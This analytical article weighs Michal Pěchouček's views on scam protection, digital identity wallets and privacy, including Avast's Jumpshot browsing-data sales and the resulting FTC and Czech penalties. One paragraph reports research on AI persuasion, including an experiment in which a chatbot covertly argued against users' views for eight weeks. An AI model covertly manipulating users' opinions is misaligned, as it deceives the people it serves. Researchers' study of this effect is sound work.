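The study tested lessons given after a mistake, not the continuous personal advice that Pěchouček's Fitbit would give. People who completed an interactive lesson did better later, although they may have been more careful to begin with. But most employees spent a minute or less on the training page, and many closed it at once. If staff won't read a page their employer shows them, a voluntary app will struggle to hold a household's attention. Pěchouček told CXOTalk that when his own team built tools to explain the privacy effects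 of apps and websites, users weren't ready to act on the information.

The British refund rules have clearly helped victims. According to the Payment Systems Regulator, firms returned 88 per cent of the money lost in eligible cases during the first nine months. There is less evidence that the rules have reduced fraud. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reported that losses to this type of fraud rose by 12 per cent in the first half of 2025 from a year earlier, although the number of cases fell. The fall in cases is evidence against the fear that guaranteed refunds would make people careless. The rise in losses may have had other causes, and there is no comparable country without the rules to measure Britain against. The social network that carried the scam advertisement also pays nothing under the British scheme, a gap the Australian law is meant to close.

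For ordinary fraud, the case for putting the main burden on institutions is stronger than the case for training users. Pěchouček didn't reject a shared burden, and the 2024 white paper calls for action by citizens, companies and governments. His successors at Gen have moved away from his position. Luis Corrons, who wrote the foreword to the company's latest threat report, argued that people can't check every booking or advertisement, so protection has to work closer to the moment when they decide to trust something. In *Norton Launches Enhanced AI-Powered Scam Protection Across Cyber Safety Lineup*, a company release published by Scoop, Norton now promotes Genie's protection as "set it and forget it", which is very nearly the promise Pěchouček had called a mistake.

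### From scams to manipulation

His case for engaged users is stronger against attacks that involve no single fraudulent payment to block. In 2023 he predicted that attackers would move from deceptions that need one click to months of manipulation, shifting people between echo chambers until they became easier to exploit. He had already told the Modern CTO Podcast that a cognitive attack could lead someone to give a card number to a fraudster or to decide against vaccination.

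This stretches the term a long way. A bank can establish that a website isn't its own, but a security company has no similar way to establish that a customer's opinion is the result of an attack. Pěchouček saw the danger and rejected the idea of a browser filter that hides false news. He said it couldn't be built, and that it would weaken his "mental fitness" and take away his right to decide what to believe. His argument is good for news but much weaker for fake bank pages, which Avast blocked throughout his time there with no noticeable harm to anyone's judgement.

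Two experiments from 2026 test parts of his forecast. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Pěchouček was right to take machine persuasion seriously. But Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found little sign that slow, hidden persuasion works. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

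The result suggests that he was wrong about where the danger lay, although a political opinion isn't the same as a willingness to send money, and one chatbot can't reproduce the echo chambers he had in mind. Open persuasion was far more powerful, and a fraudster who spends weeks winning someone's confidence before asking for money is also persuading openly, under a false name. Seeing the persuasion may not protect people much, since many in the open conversation could see it and still changed their minds.

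Since becoming rector, Pěchouček has emphasised people's role even more. In May 2026 he said that universities must teach students to resist algorithmic manipulation, and recommended mathematics as the best medicine, according to Czech Technical University. That month he told the Czech magazine Hrot that the biggest danger of AI was not a machine takeover but that "a person gradually loses his ability to make decisions for himself" (Goldbergerová, 2026). But he also signed a petition that spring asking the Czech government to restrict smartphones in schools because they disrupt children's attention and take up time they could spend creatively, Czech Technical University reported in July.

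## Privacy and trust in a company that collects user data

Scammers need data about a victim to personalise a scam, and Pěchouček's third argument was about where that data should be kept. On CXOTalk, Krigsman complained that companies, even security companies such as the password manager LastPass, promise to invest in security only after a breach. Pěchouček thought the more basic problem was collecting many users' private data in one place, which he called "the wrong design of the Internet". Such collections are worth attacking because a thief who breaks into one can steal hundreds of thousands of identities and passwords. If users kept their own data, the thief would have to attack them one at a time.

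He therefore wanted people to keep their identity data themselves, in a digital wallet, which is software that lets them prove facts about the data on request. A company could check the wallet without storing a copy of the data, so it would also avoid the risk of keeping a database of it.

In their 2024 white paper, Somol and colleagues, including Pěchouček, traced problems with online privacy and trust to the internet's origins. It began as a tool for narrow military and academic purposes, with no built-in way to establish who someone is or to protect privacy. In the physical world, people learn from childhood to recognise individuals and to tell friendly behaviour from dangerous behaviour, and they can rely on shared institutions such as the police, courts and banks. Online, it is harder to tell whether a person exists, what they want and whether they are telling the truth. Somol and colleagues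 also warned that people often give up their data in exchange for "free" services.

The comparison omits that much of ordinary life is anonymous. Anyone can buy a newspaper with cash without giving a name, and an internet that identified everybody would be useful to an authoritarian state like the one Pěchouček grew up in. A digital identity wallet avoids much of this problem because it can prove a fact about a person without revealing their name.

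### Proving an age without showing a birth date

Suppose an online service has to know that a customer is over 18. One common design works like this:

1. A government office that already knows the customer's date of birth prepares separate entries, such as the name, the date of birth and "over 18: yes".
2. It adds a long random number to each entry and calculates a fingerprint of the two together. It then signs the list of fingerprints digitally and sends everything to the customer's wallet.
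3. When the service asks for proof of age, the wallet sends the signed list, the "over 18" entry and the random number for that entry.
4. The service calculates the fingerprint, finds it in the list and checks the office's signature. The other fingerprints tell it nothing.
5. The wallet also signs a fresh message with a secret key stored on the phone, so a thief can't simply reuse a copy of the list.

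A century has only about 36,500 possible birth dates, so without the random numbers the service could calculate the fingerprint of every date and see which one matched.

Two services could still compare their signed lists and discover that they share a customer. A wallet can prevent this by using a new list each time, or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a valid signature exists without revealing it. But the government office keeps its own record, so wallets reduce the number of databases but don't eliminate them.

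Avast invested in this idea by agreeing to buy Evernym, an American developer of digital credentials, in December 2021 and SecureKey, a Canadian identity company, in March 2022. Both became part of Gen through the merger that September. Six months later, Pěchouček still described the wallet as a change the internet needed, and he didn't name a Gen product that provided one. Genie and the products that followed it look for scams and don't hold credentials.

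### Tracking, recommendations and all-or-nothing privacy

Pěchouček didn't want to abolish tracking, because personalised services depend on it. He advised people to notice when and why companies track them, to delete cookies and to ask companies to erase their data where the law gives them that right. But he saw a drawback in personalisation even when nobody steals the data. The more a company knows about someone, the better it can guess what they want, and the fewer alternatives it shows them. He regarded this as a form of manipulation.

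He therefore wanted people to be able to find out why recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos, articles or products to show, made a particular suggestion. If YouTube suggested a video, for example, he wanted the viewer to be able to see which things they had watched, skipped or posted led to it. He thought that only the companies had powerful technology. An industry had developed to protect users from the first malware, and he believed a similar one was needed to protect their privacy and guard them against manipulation.

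The analogy with antivirus has a practical weakness. An antivirus program can inspect a malicious file because the file is on the user's computer, but YouTube's recommender runs on Google's servers. An outside tool can record what YouTube suggests and infer possible reasons, but a reliable explanation would need Google's cooperation or a law that compelled it.

Pěchouček concluded from his team's work on privacy tools that users largely treated privacy as all or nothing. He said that people who didn't care about it used Google Search and people who did used the search engine DuckDuckGo, which promises not to track them, with "nothing in between", but he gave no figures. He wanted software that would let people vary their privacy settings by activity, search topic and location, and that would learn from their past choices.

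Users may choose all or nothing partly because most products offer no other option. Software that learns users' privacy preferences has to watch what they do, so they must first trust the company that makes it, and Avast had already given its users a strong reason to distrust it.

### What Jumpshot sold

Avast bought Jumpshot, a rival antivirus company, in 2013 and turned it into a data-analysis business early the next year. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, later investigated. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Avast's antivirus programs, browser and browser extensions collected addresses of the pages people visited, their search queries and the contents of cookies other companies had placed on their computers. Jumpshot sold browsing data from 2014 to January 2020. It had more than 100 customers, earned tens of millions of dollars and never deleted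 any of the data, which by the end exceeded eight petabytes, or eight million gigabytes.

Avast had advertised its extensions as a way to block "annoying tracking cookies that collect data on your browsing activities". The FTC alleged that the extensions tracked people more thoroughly than ordinary cookies could. Jumpshot sold paying customers' data too.

Many of the feeds listed each page visited, the exact time, the device type and the city. Most also included a persistent identifier for the browser, so a buyer could follow one person from site to site. The FTC looked at 100 entries out of trillions and found a paper on the symptoms of breast cancer, directions between two places on Google Maps, and a link to a French dating site that contained a member's ID.

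Avast removed names, email addresses and other direct identifiers before handing the data over. The Czech data protection authority (ÚOOÚ) explained why this wasn't enough in its *Décision n° UOOU-01025/20-94* of 14 March 2022. Suppose the data shows that browser 7F3A completed an order at an online shop at 20:14:07 on 3 May, and the shop's records show only one order at that second, from a named customer. If the shop buys the data, it can identify 7F3A as that customer and see their other online activity in the data, including purchases from competitors.

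Some of Jumpshot's contracts were designed to let buyers match its data with data from other companies. In December 2017 Jumpshot agreed to supply the advertising group Omnicom with every click by half of its users in six countries, for about two million dollars a year. Omnicom could link Jumpshot's identifiers to those of two data companies, Neustar and LiveRamp. The FTC said that when Jumpshot forbade buyers to identify people, it never checked whether they obeyed.

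In May 2015 Avast's chief technology officer wrote on the company's forum that Jumpshot's customers received only combined results, and only for websites with at least 20 observed users. These limits would have made it much harder to single anyone out, but according to the FTC, Jumpshot was selling individual records.

### Pěchouček and the closure of Jumpshot

Pěchouček joined Avast more than four years after its then technology chief wrote that post. On 30 August 2019, two days before he started, Avast and Jumpshot signed a new data agreement that was to run until the end of 2028. He was chief technology officer during the last five months of the sales, but the FTC's complaint doesn't name him, and there is no evidence that he made any decisions about them.

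Google banned Avast's extensions from its Chrome store in late 2019, and PCMag and Motherboard reported on Jumpshot's sales in January 2020. On 30 January, Vlček announced that he and the board had decided to close Jumpshot immediately. Fortune (2020) reported that the Czech authority opened a preliminary investigation in February.

Pěchouček didn't mention Jumpshot on CXOTalk three years later, and Krigsman didn't ask about it. Pěchouček criticised databases of private data and the knowledge companies build up about their users, while working for a company that had recently sold such data. Jumpshot is a good example of the danger he described. But a wallet wouldn't have prevented it, because a wallet limits what people hand over when asked for proof, and Avast's software collected the browsing data in the background.

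### The penalties and Avast's reply

ÚOOÚ fined Avast 351 million Czech crowns, about 13.9 million euros, for passing on personal data without a legal basis and failing to inform users properly. The offence period ran only from April 2019 until July, when Avast began asking users for direct consent. Avast appealed, and the head of the authority rejected the appeal on 10 April 2024. The EDPB, which coordinates Europe's data protection authorities, puts the number of affected users at roughly 100 million in its *Summary Final Decision Art 60* (2025).

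On 30 September 2025 Prague's municipal court upheld the finding that Avast had committed both offences but annulled the user count and the fine (Městský soud v Praze, 2025). The head of the authority had taken the figure of 100 million users from Jumpshot's own advertising, while accepting that Jumpshot also had data from other sources. The court sent the case back to the authority to decide only how many users were affected and how large the fine should be.

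At the hearing, Avast said the number of users was between 33 and 54 million, according to the Municipal Court in Prague's full judgment, *Rozsudek*. The authority replied that eight petabytes spread over 54 million users would mean about 20,000 web addresses per person per month, which it found implausible. That is nearly 700 a day, but a single page can load dozens of images and other files from separate addresses, which Avast's software also recorded. The authority argued more convincingly that even 54 million users is an enormous number.

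In the United States, Avast agreed to pay 16.5 million dollars, less than 2 per cent of its 2020 revenue, in a settlement that the FTC announced in February 2024 and made final in June. The FTC's *Decision* bars Avast from selling or sharing browsing data from its own products for advertising. It also required Avast to delete Jumpshot's data and any models Jumpshot had built from it. In 2025 the FTC began sending claim forms to people who had bought the software, according to its case page, *In the Matter of Avast Limited*.

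Avast told the Czech authority that it had anonymised the data and used it only to analyse statistical trends. It also argued that a later punishment would be unfair because the authority had already inspected the company and accepted its improvements. In the American case, Avast neither admitted nor denied the allegations. In a statement published by SecurityWeek, it stressed that it had closed Jumpshot voluntarily. The FTC points out that the closure came after the agency had formally demanded information from Avast.

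The claim that the data was anonymous is the weakest part of this reply. ÚOOÚ answered that a long browsing history is unique to a person, so removing the name doesn't make it anonymous. Avast acknowledged in its contract with Jumpshot that the data might include personal data.

### Can a security company collect data only for security?

Pěchouček said Avast had "fantastic data" for detecting attacks because it could see nearly half a billion devices. His plans for a "cybersecurity Fitbit" also depended on records of people's browsing, and he told the Modern CTO Podcast that Avast could personalise protection because it had data on how users behaved. This browsing and behavioural data is close to what Jumpshot sold.

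In principle, a company can limit telemetry to what security requires. To block a new phishing page for everyone, Avast needs the page's address and perhaps the number of devices that encountered it, but not what the visitor read an hour earlier. It can delete the device's identifier after a few days, keep the data from its marketing staff and refuse to sell it. The company also has a commercial reason to protect privacy, since people who distrust an antivirus program can remove it.

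Before October 2018, Avast's privacy policies said it would collect browsing data only to find the source of an infection. According to the FTC, Jumpshot had by then been selling the data for about four years. Users couldn't have discovered this for themselves, because when a program sends a web address to the company for a security check, they can't see whether the company then deletes the address or sells it.

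Inspections can also miss privacy problems. From July 2018 to March 2019, while Avast's subsidiary Jumpshot was selling user data, the Czech data protection authority (ÚOOÚ) inspected how Avast handled that data. The inspection compared the privacy of free and paying users and found that Avast couldn't demonstrate that it complied with the law, but it didn't primarily examine whether the processing was lawful. Avast started asking users for consent a few months later, so the inspection may have helped, but the company then cited the inspection in its own defence.

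The FTC's order is stricter. For each product, Avast must record who decided to collect browsing data, the purpose of collecting it, and how long the company will keep it. An outside assessor must test the privacy programme every two years for 20 years and may not rely mainly on the managers' word. A senior officer must certify compliance each year, and Avast must publish the certificate. Each violation of the order can cost up to 51,744 dollars, the FTC said when it announced the settlement.

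This gives users much better protection than a privacy policy, though they still have to rely on the assessor and the FTC. Only the first assessment goes to the FTC automatically, and Avast keeps the later ones unless the agency asks for them. The order also lets Avast use browsing data to advertise its own products, and it sets no fixed limit on how much the company may collect for security. Avast says in its current help pages that it either deletes personal data it no longer needs or removes everything that could identify the user. After Jumpshot, deleting the data is more convincing than removing identifying details.

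Detection on the user's device comes closest to Pěchouček's principle that data should stay with the person. The company can send each device a list of short codes calculated from the addresses of known dangerous pages. The browser calculates the code of every page the user opens and compares it with the list. Nothing leaves the device unless a code matches. The browser then sends the company only that code, receives the full fingerprints of all dangerous pages that share it, and checks the page against them. The web has far more addresses than the about 4.3 billion possible values of a 32-bit code, so the code alone doesn't reveal which page the user opened, although the company can sometimes guess.

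Outsiders can check much of this by watching what the program sends from their own computers. They can't check what happens on a company's servers, so moving the work to the device lets people test part of the company's promise. Protection is somewhat weaker, because a downloaded list is always slightly out of date and many scam sites are short-lived. Somebody's device also has to report a new site before the company can add it to everyone else's list.
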